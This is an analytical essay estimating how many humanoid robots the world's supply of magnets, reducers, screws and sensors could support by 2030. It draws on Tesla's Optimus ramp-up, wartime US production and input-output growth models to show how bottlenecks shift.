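A car can easily carry a few extra kilograms of motor, but in a humanoid, a heavier elbow motor gives the shoulder more to lift, so the shoulder may need a larger motor too. Neodymium magnets without the scarcer metals are therefore the most promising option for robots, especially in joints that carry light loads and stay cool. They would still depend on Chinese neodymium, which China could also restrict. Its October 2025 control list already included one substitute, holmium, which magnet makers can use in place of some dysprosium.

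### Restrictions by buyers' governments

Importing countries also restrict supply. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense added Unitree, a leading Chinese humanoid maker, to its list of Chinese military companies. On 28 July the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates wireless devices, announced plans to restrict imports of new foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots, according to TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026). TrendForce expected China to make nearly 70% of the world's humanoids that year.

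If that share held, a forecast of ten million robots a year would include about seven million from China. Even if China cut off magnets to every foreign robot maker, and those makers found no other supply, world output would fall by at most about three million. Chinese companies could make up some of the difference using the magnets China no longer exported, as long as other countries were willing to buy their robots.

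The United States could be in a much worse position. If Chinese magnets were cut off and new Chinese robots barred, American buyers would get only the robots that manufacturers could build with other magnets or magnets already in stock. A forecast of world production could therefore be nearly right while a forecast for American factories was off by years.

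## Calculating how many robots today's parts supply could support

Even if China sold magnets freely to every robot maker, they would still compete for a few precision parts. A part's *component ceiling* is the maximum number of robots per year that the world's current output of that part could supply if all of it went to robots. For two kinds of gearbox, the ceiling is about 500,000 humanoids a year, one twentieth of the ten million in the forecast.

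### What goes into a joint

An actuator combines a motor with a reducer, an encoder and sometimes a force sensor. Actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, which total roughly $30,000 to $150,000 per robot, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*.

The motor has a ring of permanent magnets and copper coils wound on a steel core. Current in the coils pulls the magnets round. Automatic machines wind the coils and stamp the steel, and the car industry already makes similar motors in huge numbers. Factories make the magnets by pressing a powdered alloy into shape and heating it until the grains fuse.

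Precision reducers come in three main kinds. The examples below show how many times the motor turns for each turn of the joint, and Denain and Rivière give the typical locations.

| Reducer | How it works | Example | Typical location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | A central gear drives several others that roll around inside a toothed ring | 12 teeth in the centre, 72 on the ring: 7 turns | Thighs and other joints that carry weight |
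| Cycloidal (or RV) | An off-centre shaft makes a disc with a wavy edge wobble inside a ring of pins | 39 waves, 40 pins: 39 turns | Elbows |
| Strain-wave (or harmonic) | An oval plug bends a thin toothed steel cup against a rigid toothed ring | 200 teeth on the cup, 202 on the ring: 100 turns | Wrists and fingers |

Slowing the motor by a factor of 100 multiplies its turning force by almost 100, with the rest lost to friction. The strain-wave reducer does this in a very small space, but the cup bends twice with each turn of the plug, so its steel must withstand hundreds of millions of bends without cracking.

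Some joints push and pull in a straight line using a *planetary roller screw*, in which threaded rollers sit between a threaded shaft and a nut. The rollers spread the load over many points of contact, so a slim screw can lift a heavy leg. Ball screws use steel balls instead of rollers and carry less load for their size. In a lead screw, the simplest kind, the nut slides directly on the shaft.

An encoder measures the angle of a joint, usually by reading a pattern of lines or magnets on a disc. A force or torque sensor contains a piece of metal that bends slightly under load, and thin gauges on its surface turn the bending into an electrical signal. No two sensors bend exactly the same way, so the maker has to load each one with known forces and record its response. McKinsey notes that this calibration is still only partly automated, so a sensor company can't expand just by buying more machine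 tools.

### Why precision grinding is slow to expand

The teeth of a reducer and the threads of a roller screw have to be accurate to within micrometres, or thousandths of a millimetre. For many of these parts, the manufacturer cuts the shape in fairly soft steel and then hardens it with heat so that it will last. The heat warps the part slightly, so a spinning abrasive wheel then grinds off the last few hundredths of a millimetre.

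Grinding is slow because rushing it overheats the steel and softens the hardened surface. The grinding wheel also wears down, so the machine has to stop and reshape it. Room temperature affects accuracy too. A steel gear 100 mm across grows by about 1.2 micrometres with each degree Celsius, so if the workshop is five degrees warmer in the afternoon, gears ground to the same measured size will be about 6 micrometres too small once they cool. That could be the whole permitted error. A new factory needs good temperature control, good measuring equipment, and people who can work out why gear quality changes from one day to the next.

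Grinding the gears also takes a lot of machines. Suppose a planetary reducer has five gears and each takes ten minutes to grind. A machine that runs 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, can grind 36,000 gears a year. The world now makes 3 million planetary reducers a year, which would take about 420 such machines. Ten million humanoids would need 60 million reducers, and grinding the gears for those in a year would take about 8,300 machines.

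McKinsey disagrees with Denain and Rivière about how serious an obstacle this is, partly because they compare reducers with different products. McKinsey contrasts strain-wave reducers, which require special tooling and long qualification, with electronics, where it thinks companies can add capacity quickly. Denain and Rivière compare reducers with chips, which need nanometre accuracy and clean rooms. They also point out that Chinese reducer makers accept low margins and work close to their customers, so they can improve a design faster than the Japanese firms that used to dominate. Both comparisons seem right, since a reducer factory is probably harder to open than a circuit-board factory and much easier to open than a chip plant.

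### The ceilings

Two short formulas turn production figures into a test of the forecast:

component ceiling = world output per year ÷ number in each robot

expansion needed = target for robots per year ÷ component ceiling

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and that each humanoid needs 6 planetary and 4 cycloidal reducers. The supply of each part is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Building 10 million a year would require 20 times as many of both parts.

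| Component | Humanoids a year that current output allows | Expansion needed for ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 8-fold |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 6.7-fold |
| Lead screws | 2,500,000 | 4-fold |
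| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | 4-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 2.7-fold |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2.2-fold |

The 16,000 or so humanoids that manufacturers built in 2025 would have used only about 3% of the world's planetary and cycloidal reducers.

Many other parts are made in such large numbers that their supply puts no practical limit on robot production. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year and tens of billions of bearings. Denain and Rivière calculate that a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras, so ten million would use less than 1%.

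The figures for sensors, screws and motors are probably too low, because many manufacturers don't publish their output, so production of these parts may need to expand less than the table shows. But the table covers only ten kinds of part, while Optimus has 10,000 different ones. It can show that a forecast would require far more reducers than the world makes, but not that everything else will be available.

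### Leaving half of the supply to other buyers

Robot makers won't get the world's entire output of cycloidal reducers. Factories installed about 570,000 industrial robot arms in 2025, and if each arm used two reducers, those arms alone would have taken more than half of the reducers produced.

If other buyers keep half of today's output, the remaining parts could support at most 250,000 humanoids instead of 500,000. Supplying both those buyers and ten million humanoids would take 20.5 times today's output, compared with 20 times for the humanoids alone. Demand from other buyers therefore greatly affects how soon a shortage begins but has little effect on how much new capacity a large buildout requires.

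That holds only if other buyers' needs stay the same, and one group of buyers, the makers of quadrupeds (robot dogs), is growing fast. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that each quadruped uses 4 planetary reducers. Their central estimate for the end of 2030, after a surge in demand, is 8 to 15 million quadrupeds a year. Those would need 32 to 60 million reducers, on top of the 60 million for ten million humanoids, for a total of 31 to 40 times today's output. Even if reducer makers expanded output 30-fold, the most Denain and Rivière call plausible, 8 million quadrupeds would leave enough for only about 9.7 million humanoids. A forecaster who accepts the quadruped and humanoid estimates separately may be counting the same reducers twice.

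### Swapping one reducer for another

Engineers can sometimes use a different kind of reducer in a joint. The world makes about 17 million reducers of the three kinds, and the typical humanoid in these estimates uses 22 (6 planetary, 4 cycloidal and 12 strain-wave). Even if every reducer could do every job, the ceiling would rise only from 500,000 humanoids to about 770,000, and building ten million would still require a 13-fold expansion instead of a 20-fold one.

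Leaving out joints would save more. A robot with a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base has no thighs or knees, so it does without many of the planetary reducers. Whether such a machine counts toward the ten million depends on how the forecast defines a humanoid.

### Adding dexterous hands

The estimates above assume fairly simple hands. Denain and Rivière estimate that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, while McKinsey counts 50 in both hands combined and 28 in the rest of the body. If each actuator had its own reducer, a robot would need 78 reducers even by McKinsey's lower count, about three and a half times the typical 22.

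Tripling the number of all three kinds would cut the ceiling to about 167,000 humanoids a year and raise the expansion needed to 60-fold. This calculation is a useful warning but a crude one, because the extra reducers would go into fingers and be much smaller than those in a hip. A factory with spare capacity for hip reducers may be unable to make finger reducers, so it is better to treat these as a separate component with its own ceiling. Ten million robots a year with 44 finger reducers each would need 440 million, and there seems to be no public estimate of how many the world could make.

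Many early jobs don't require hands with humanlike fingers. Denain and Rivière give warehouse work and light manufacturing as examples, and note that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers. A forecast of ten million humanoids is therefore much more believable if most of them have grippers rather than humanlike fingers.

### How many humanoids by the end of 2030?

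Current expansion plans would roughly double reducer output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Denain and Rivière treat this expansion as a reasonable minimum. It would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand surges at the end of 2027, they think a 10- to 30-fold expansion is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million.

Based on these figures, they judge that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They think more than 15 million would require unusually good luck, especially with reducers, and would probably also require simple hands.

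Ten million is at the top of the plausible range. For reducer output to grow 20-fold in three years, it has to double about every eight months. If the new factories take a year to open, it has to double every five and a half months after that. Under current plans, it doubles about every two years.

These figures are annual rates at the end of 2030, not the number of robots built that year. If output doubles every six and a half months and reaches a rate of ten million robots a year on 31 December, factories will have built about 5.6 million during the year.

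The ranges also assume that ordinary people run the expansion. Denain and Rivière expect that capable humanoids could help build factories and make components, but only after the first few waves of production. If that help came earlier, or if very capable AI directed the work, the ranges could be too low.

### Why McKinsey worries more about screws and magnets

McKinsey's ranking of the components differs from one based on supply volume. It considers roller screws an even more acute risk than strain-wave reducers, which it thinks are harder to scale than cycloidal reducers. By volume, cycloidal reducers are among the scarcest parts in a humanoid, and the supply of roller screws could support three times as many robots as the supply of cycloidal reducers.

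| Component | Ceiling (Denain and Rivière) | Risk of a bottleneck (McKinsey) |
|---|---|---|
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | Lower than for strain-wave, because other industries use them widely |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1,000,000 | High, because few firms make them and tolerances are tight |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | Medium, because only some existing types suit a walking robot |
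| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | High for the six-axis type, because calibration is slow |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | High, because suppliers are few and substitutes limited |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | Low, because electric cars use similar ones |
| Magnets | No estimate | High, because China dominates processing |

The rankings differ mainly because they measure different things. Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots today's output would support. McKinsey, which looks as far ahead as 2035, assesses how hard it would be to increase the supply of each part, and gives a lot of weight to the number of suppliers. Roller screws are more plentiful than reducers today, but if reducer makers expanded 20-fold in three years and roller-screw makers only 5-fold, the screws would limit production to 7.5 million robots. Roller screws may be easier to avoid, since some humanoids use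 rotary actuators in every joint. But McKinsey expects more manufacturers to combine rotary and linear actuators, and the linear ones use roller screws.

If a humanoid's motors need 3 kg of magnets, the roughly 600 tons a month that the United States imported from China in 2024 would be enough for 2.4 million humanoids a year, and the United States is only one of many buyers. The world therefore makes enough magnets for far more robots than its supply of reducers allows, but a buyer without a Chinese export licence may still get none. McKinsey is right to call magnets a risk, and Denain and Rivière have good reason to focus on reducers when estimating world output.

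McKinsey also notes that companies such as Bosch Rexroth and THK make plenty of linear guides, the rails that guide a moving part in a straight line, but only some production lines can make the small, durable ones a humanoid needs. A simple count of parts misses this difference. If the same is true of encoders or screws, the real ceilings are lower than the table suggests.

### Tesla's first months of production

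Tesla has tried harder than most companies to build humanoids in large numbers, and its experience suggests that something other than the world's supply of parts has limited production so far.

A full transcript of the April call confirms the wording of Musk's remark about the slowest part (Alvarez (2026), *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). An investor had asked what rate Tesla expected to reach by the end of the year, and Musk was explaining why he couldn't predict it for a new product on a new production line. In January he had similarly said of Optimus and Tesla's Cybercab that production speeds up more slowly when a product has more new parts and steps (Fortune (2026)). Both remarks were about getting a factory started, so they are weaker evidence about what would limit an industry making ten million robots a year.

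In July Musk told investors that Optimus had "no supply chain", according to a transcript published by AllMind AI (2026). A new electric car can use wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, but Tesla had to find or create a source for nearly every part of the robot, and it makes many of them itself. Musk also said that Tesla would run short of AI chips for Optimus unless it built Terafab, its planned chip factory. Although he was promoting Terafab, AI chips belong on a forecaster's list of parts to check, and the ceilings listed above omit them.

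Optimus output then rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, according to a report by The Information summarised in Lambert (2026), *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000. Tesla has not confirmed these numbers. Its third-quarter results included no output figure for Optimus, according to 易 (2026), *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

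At 400 robots a week, Tesla would build about 21,000 a year. If each had 6 planetary reducers, they would use about 4% of the world's output, so the limit set by world output can't explain Tesla's difficulties in 2026. But Tesla plans to build 20,000 robots a week at Fremont, and that line alone would need twice as many reducers as the whole world makes now.

Tesla also uses gearboxes of its own design, so a shortage of its custom gears could stop its production line even if other companies had standard reducers to spare.

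### Parts shortages and design faults

In October 2026 Musk said that Tesla would start delivering Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027. That is at the late end of his April estimate, when he hoped the robot would be useful outside Tesla "sometime next year". *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk blamed the robot's hands, durability and AI. A Tesla engineer added that the reliability of some custom gears was still a concern.

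Most of these are design faults. One way to tell a design fault from a shortage is to ask whether doubling deliveries of the part would lead to more working robots. It would if Tesla were short of good hands, but not if the hands break because of their design, since the extra hands would break too.

| Reported problem | Main cause | Would more of the same part help? |
|---|---|---|
| Hands break or wear out | Design | No |
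| Custom gears may be unreliable | Design, possibly also manufacturing | Not much |
| Parts are misaligned on the assembly line | Manufacturing | No |
| Suppliers can't maintain quality at high volume | Shortage of usable parts | Yes, if enough of them pass inspection |
| Robots can't do general tasks | AI | No |

The supplier problem most resembles the shortages in the ceiling calculations. If a supplier ships 1,000 gear sets a week and 400 fail inspection, Tesla can build only 600 robots a week, even though the supplier's stated capacity is 1,000. A count of world output that includes rejected parts will overstate the ceiling in the same way.

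Hands are especially difficult because they contain many small moving parts. Suppose a pair of hands has 50 actuators, and each has a 99.9% chance of lasting through a month of work. The chance that all 50 last the month is 95%, but the chance that all 50 last a year is only 55%. Musk said Tesla had to make sure the robot didn't wear out after a month of use.

Poor durability can also create a parts shortage later. If a million working robots each need a new pair of hands every year, replacing them will take as many hands each year as building a million new robots. The ceilings above leave out replacement parts, so they are too high for any part that wears out quickly.

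Design changes also slow down suppliers. McKinsey expects them to invest in specialised production lines once designs are stable and orders are predictable for several years, and neither condition is fully met yet. Tesla said in October that its manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product, but Musk said parts of the design were still changing, the Chinese business news service Yicai reported in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026). A gear maker that bought tooling for the current Optimus hand could find that tooling useless six months later.

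Musk expected to solve the remaining problems around the end of 2027, when demand surges in Denain and Rivière's scenario. If he is right, suppliers could start building for a settled design as the scenario's three years begin. If the hands take another year, suppliers of hand parts would probably start a year late, and the scenario's two years of full-speed production would shrink to about one, at least for robots with dexterous hands.

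## Predicting where the next shortage will appear

If reducer makers expanded as fast as robot makers wanted, some other part would soon limit production. A forecaster who looks only at today's scarcest part may predict the first year of a buildout correctly but be badly wrong about the third.

### Goldratt's five steps

Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist turned management writer, developed a procedure for factories whose bottleneck keeps moving. According to *A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints (TOC)*, the procedure was implicit in the earliest versions of his novel *The Goal* and explicit by 1990.

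1. Identify the constraint.
2. Get as much out of it as possible without major spending.
3. Run everything else at the pace the constraint needs.
4. Expand the constraint.
5. If it no longer limits output, go back to step 1.

Suppose a workshop can harden 450 gears a week, grind 300 and test 400. Hardening cracks one gear in ten, and workers find the cracks only in the final test, so the workshop ships 270 good gears. The grinder is the constraint. If workers check for cracks before grinding, they no longer waste grinding time on bad gears, and output rises to 300. Running the grinder through meal breaks raises output by a fifth, to 360. The furnace then has to harden only 400 gears a week to supply 360 good ones, so the manager caps it at 400 to stop half-finished gears piling up.

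Next the workshop buys a second grinder, which doubles grinding capacity to 720. Output stays at 360 because the furnace is still running under the old cap. Goldratt warns against this in his fifth step: "do not allow inertia to cause a system constraint". Kettering University's *5 Steps to Understanding and Applying the Theory of Constraints* also says that a constraint can be a policy as well as a physical part of the system.

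Once the manager lifts the cap, output rises to 400 gears a week, the most the workshop can test. A second testing station would then add only five more, because the furnace can't supply more than 405 sound gears a week. The manager could have worked all this out before buying the grinder.

### Five years or one

Suppose a robot buildout will run into five constraints, and each takes a year to relieve. An industry that waits for each constraint to stop production before working on it will need five years. If it starts on all five at once, it will need about one year. If it foresees only three, it can relieve those in the first year, but it will then run into the other two one after the other and finish after three years.

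Expanding everything at once saves less time if the projects need the same equipment. If all five require new grinding machines and the machine makers can equip only one project a year, the last project will still finish in the fifth year.

Even with good planning, a product that needs many parts will usually have some arrive late, just as Optimus's 10,000 parts would rarely all arrive on time. If each part has a 1% chance of a long delay, the chance that every part arrives on time is 37% for a product with 100 parts and almost zero for one with 1,000. On average, ten of the 1,000 parts will be late.

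These delays overlap, though. If ten parts are each six months late and their makers all started at the same time, the product is six months late, not five years. Foresight can therefore keep delays from adding up, even though it can't prevent all of them.

### Machine tools, metals and rubber in wartime

The United States had a long series of shortages as it built up its war industry after 1939. One of the first was in machine tools, which shape metal parts and include lathes, grinders and milling machines. Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* reports that toolmakers raised their deliveries from $200 million in 1939 to $840 million in 1941. The War Production Board, the agency that directed war industry, then asked them for $166 million a month, two thirds more than the rate they had just reached.

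Part of the trouble was poor foresight. According to American Machinist, a trade magazine, officials were convinced the country needed new plants but generally didn't realise the buildings would be useless without machine tools. The wait for tools also delayed every later stage of production. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* noted in 1942 that most weapons then in use were six months old and came from plants that had opened in 1941, using tools ordered even earlier.

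In December 1942 the Board announced that tool output was 15 times that of 1939, but that toolmakers still had over $1 billion of unfilled orders, or nine months' work (Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942)). These claims are hard to reconcile, because a billion dollars in nine months is about $1.3 billion a year, which is only between six and seven times the 1939 deliveries that Time reported. The backlog is more useful to a forecaster than the output figure because it shows how long a new customer would have to wait.

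The next great worry was metals, above all aluminium for aircraft. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* records that American aluminium output grew about sixfold between 1939 and the end of 1943. Then aircraft orders fell, and producers closed about half of the country's aluminium ingot capacity during 1944.

A forecaster looking for the next shortage should check the substitutes for whatever is short now. Lead was so plentiful early in the war that manufacturers used it in place of tin, zinc and aluminium, but it later ran short. Government stocks fell from 265,000 tons in April 1943 to 90,000 at the end of 1944, about one month's supply. Lumber, leather and textiles also ran short in 1944, partly because manufacturers had used such materials to save metal and partly because workers had left for the army or better-paid war factories.

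A material can also be plentiful in one form and scarce in another. Aircraft companies cut their orders for aluminium sheet in the summer of 1944, when they expected Germany to collapse, and the sheet mills let workers go. When orders jumped again in December, there were plenty of ingots but too few workers to roll them into sheet.

Rubber was the hardest case. Japan's conquests cut off 90% of America's natural rubber in early 1942. The United States had made only 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941, and it made 753,000 tons in 1944. Denain and Rivière point out that this expansion took four years even with massive government funding. A stockpile of natural rubber, which peaked at 633,000 tons in 1942, helped fill the gap, but only 96,000 tons remained at the end of 1944.

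By then the army needed more large tyres, which still required some natural rubber. Carbon black and tyre cord were short too, and the steel wire inside the tyres had to come from mills that also had urgent orders for telephone wire and wire rope.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The government first tried to share out scarce materials by giving orders priority ratings. A factory had to fill an order rated A-1 before one rated A-2. But officials gave so many orders the top rating that it no longer guaranteed materials and became merely a "hunting license" for them, according to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996). Splitting A-1 into ten grades didn't solve the problem, and the government later added higher ratings.

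The ratings also did little to keep different programmes in balance. Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* quotes the historian Alan Milward, who found that the government helped build new factories that had no chance of getting the raw materials they needed.

In November 1942 the War Production Board announced the *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), which instead rationed quantities of carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium in listed forms and shapes. Subcontractors sent their bills of materials to the main contractors, who added their own needs and passed the totals to the agency buying the weapons. The Board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agency divided its allotment among its contractors, who passed shares on to their subcontractors. Each share came with a number that worked as a ration ticket at the metal mill.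 By mid-1943 fourteen agencies were receiving quarterly allotments, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

Suppose the army wants 1,000 tanks that take 30 tons of steel each, and the navy wants 20 ships that take 2,000 tons each. Together they need 70,000 tons, but the mills can make only 56,000. If the Board cuts both requests by a fifth, the army knows it will get 800 tanks and can order 800 engines. Without the cut, it might order 1,000 engines and have 200 left over, made from metal that someone else needed.

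The real requests were just as unrealistic. For the last quarter of 1943, agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, but the Board expected a supply of 15.4 million. The agencies exaggerated partly because they knew the Board would cut whatever they asked for.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late to rescue war production. Many historians credit it with the rescue because munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff's monthly figures show that output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Growth had sped up in January 1942, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and for most kinds of munitions it did not speed up again when the plan arrived. By the third quarter of 1943, agencies were passing on only 93% of the carbon steel they received, which suggests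 that steel was no longer very scarce.

They think the early delay was mostly the time needed to build factories, and that high profits then drew companies into war work. The monthly figures are strong evidence that the plan didn't cause the surge, but they can't show how fast industry would have grown if the government had not paid for so many of the plants.

### How fast wartime production grew

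Denain and Rivière compare annual growth before and after several sudden rises in demand. The last column below shows the result of applying those growth rates for three years to their assumed rate of 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Humanoids a year after three years at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber | About 1.0-fold | 4.65-fold | 20 million |
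| US tanks | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 18 million |
| US fighter planes | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 4.4 million |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 million |
| US and EU artillery shells (war in Ukraine) | About 1.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 1 million |
| Small attack drones (war in Ukraine) | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 460,000 |

Reaching ten million would take growth of about 3.7-fold a year. Only American tanks and synthetic rubber grew that fast, and both started from almost nothing. Gropman reports that the United States built 309 tanks in 1940 and 29,500 in 1943. The car industry made 80% of the tanks and tank parts, using capacity freed when the government stopped car production in February 1942. A peacetime robot buildout would have to compete with car production for workers and machines.

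### Tesla's Model 3

A single company can go through the same sequence in a year. Tesla began building the Model 3, its first mass-market car, in July 2017 and aimed to make 5,000 a week by the end of that year. It built only 260 in the third quarter. The main constraint was a battery module assembly line in Nevada, where Tesla had to redo a contractor's automation work.

In November Tesla postponed the 5,000-a-week target to the end of March 2018, and in January it postponed the target again, to the end of June. As battery production improved, the car assembly line in California became the bottleneck. Tesla had automated too much of it, and Musk had a complicated network of conveyors removed. The company added another assembly line in a large tent and built 5,031 cars in the last week of June, six months after the original deadline. By September it was short of trucks to carry finished cars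 to customers.

None of these constraints was a global parts shortage, so a study of component supply in 2017 would have missed them all. The trouble on the car assembly line mattered little until batteries arrived in large numbers.

### AI data centres and the memory shortage

In 2023 companies building AI data centres could not get enough advanced packaging, the step that joins an AI processor to stacks of memory chips known as high-bandwidth memory. In September of that year TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said his company was short of packaging capacity, not chips, and that he expected the shortage to ease in about 18 months. More packaging meant more demand for high-bandwidth memory. By May 2024 the memory maker SK Hynix had sold all it could produce that year and almost all it could produce in 2025.

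Then electricity became a limit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in. Data centres needed transformers and gas turbines, and buyers could wait years for either.

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips, had meanwhile spread to ordinary memory. The manufacturer Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory. If a factory moves 15% of its wafers from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, it loses 15% of its output in gigabytes and gains back about 5%, so its total output falls by about 10%. Ordinary memory prices rose steeply from late 2025, and makers of phones, computers and cars had to compete for the remaining supply.

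The shortage did reach carmakers, at least by raising their costs. In January 2026 General Motors said it expected memory to become more expensive that year. Cars need memory for their screens and driver-assistance computers, and they often use older types that the largest memory manufacturers were phasing out. Carmakers could easily afford to pay more, but that would help only if a supplier set aside chips for them. It is harder to tell how many cars went unbuilt because of the memory shortage, since carmakers were also short of Nexperia's basic components in 2026.

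### Signs of the next constraint

Lengthening lead times are probably the most useful public sign of a coming shortage, because they show that orders are arriving faster than a supplier can fill them. But double ordering can lengthen a queue even when nobody needs more parts. Short lead times can also mislead. For example, a screw maker may deliver within a week only because its customers are waiting for gearboxes and can't use more screws yet.

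A price jump can mean that most buyers are desperate or that only a few are. Neon prices soared in 2022, yet chip plants kept running. Fixed prices can hide a shortage completely. The American government controlled many prices during the war, so a forecaster would have learned more from toolmakers' order backlogs or the shrinking lead stockpile.

Prepayments are stronger evidence, since a buyer rarely pays years ahead for something it can get next month. Some gas turbine customers have paid non-refundable fees to reserve production slots. But a rich company may also prepay to keep supplies from its rivals or to help a small supplier build a factory. If the money is for a factory, the prepayment may be a sign that the shortage will soon ease.

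Buyers sometimes take over a supplier instead. Tesla bought Grohmann, a German maker of automated production equipment, shortly before ramping up Model 3 production, and Grohmann later built a new line for the battery modules. The purchase was a good clue that production equipment would be a problem. But companies also buy suppliers to cut costs or protect a design. A takeover can also create a shortage for other buyers, because the supplier may stop serving them, as Grohmann did with other carmakers.

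All four signs tend to appear when a part is already scarce. To find the next constraint, a forecaster has to estimate how fast the supply of each part can grow. Here are three hypothetical parts and the number of robots each could support.

| | Yearly growth | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | 4-fold | 500,000 | 2 million | 8 million | 32 million |
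| Part B | 1.5-fold | 1.5 million | 2.3 million | 3.4 million | 5.1 million |
| Part C | 1.2-fold | 4 million | 4.8 million | 5.8 million | 6.9 million |

Part A limits production for a little over a year, and then part B does. During that first year, part A has long lead times and high prices, while the makers of part B have spare capacity and little reason to build more. But if a new factory for part B takes a year to open, they need to start building it while they still have spare capacity.

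## Calculating long-run growth: slowest input or average

In a three-year buildout, reducer makers can expand only as fast as people supply them with grinding machines, buildings and trained workers. Over a longer period, robots could make the machines, put up the buildings and do the work. An economy that builds its own workers can direct more of its output to whatever is scarce, so a shortage lasts only until the economy has built enough equipment to end it. How fast such an economy grows depends on how much equipment its industries need.

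### Input-output tables

An input-output table has a column for each industry, listing what that industry bought from every other in a year. The column for aircraft includes aluminium, and the column for aluminium includes electricity and ore. The newest full American tables are for 2017 and cover 402 industries. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry holds.

Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he was right to within a couple of percentage points. That is encouraging, but a robot economy would differ from today's far more than the economy of 1950 differed from that of 1945.

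The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Economists call this rate the *von Neumann growth rate*.

### Two industries that build each other

Suppose an economy makes only robots and machine tools. Prices are fixed, nothing wears out, and production uses up no materials. Each industry needs the following equipment in place.

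| Equipment in place | To make $1 of robots a year | To make $1 of machine tools a year |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | $0.2 | $0.3 |
| Machine tools | $0.4 | $1.0 |
| Total | $0.6 | $1.3 |

If the economy makes $50 million of robots and $50 million of machine tools a year, it needs $25 million of robots and $70 million of machine tools in place. Its yearly output of robots is 200% of its robot stock, but its yearly output of machine tools is only 71% of its machine tool stock, so robots will pile up with no tools to use.

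A better mix is $24.4 million of robots and $75.6 million of machine tools a year. The economy then needs $27.6 million of robots in place (0.2 × 24.4 + 0.3 × 75.6) and $85.4 million of machine tools (0.4 × 24.4 + 1.0 × 75.6). For each good, yearly output is 89% of the stock in place. If the economy installs all its output immediately, both stocks grow at a rate of 0.89 a year, and output doubles every 9.4 months.

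For any number of industries, the condition is

x = g × K × x

where x is the list of yearly outputs, K is the table of equipment needs and g is the growth rate. The left side is what the industries make, and the right side is the new equipment they need in order to keep growing at rate g. The fastest steady rate is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of K, a number that mathematicians calculate from the table. With two industries, it is

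(0.2 + 1.0 + √((1.0 − 0.2)² + 4 × 0.3 × 0.4)) ÷ 2 = 1.129

and 1 ÷ 1.129 = 0.89.

The eigenvalue is also the average amount of equipment needed per dollar of output, weighted by each product's share of output. Robots make up 24.4% of output and need $0.60 of equipment per dollar, while machine tools make up 75.6% and need $1.30, so the average is $1.129.

### Adding a part that is slow to expand

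Adding a third industry, which makes a part that is very hard to produce, lowers overall growth only from 0.89 to 0.82 a year. Making $1 of the part per year takes $10 of machine tools, and the other two industries must each have $0.01 of the part in place per dollar of their yearly output. The part's makers would grow by at most 0.1 a year if they could buy tools only with the money from their own sales, but the rest of the economy can make tools for them.

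| Industry | Share of output | Equipment per $1 of yearly output | Share × equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 22.5% | $0.61 | $0.14 |
| Machine tools | 76.7% | $1.31 | $1.00 |
| The part | 0.8% | $10.00 | $0.08 |
| Whole economy | 100% | | $1.22 |

Making the part takes far more equipment per dollar than making anything else, but the economy uses so little of it that the average hardly changes. Doubling now takes 10.2 months instead of 9.4. If the other industries needed ten times as much of the part, growth would fall to 0.57.

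The result is very different if the supply of the part stays fixed at $1 million a year. Each extra dollar of yearly output elsewhere needs a cent's worth of the part, so the other industries can add at most $100 million to their yearly output each year. That is enough to double an economy that makes $100 million a year, but an economy a hundred times larger would grow by only 1%. If the parts also wear out after five years, at most $5 million of them will ever be in place, so the other industries can never make more than $500 million a year.

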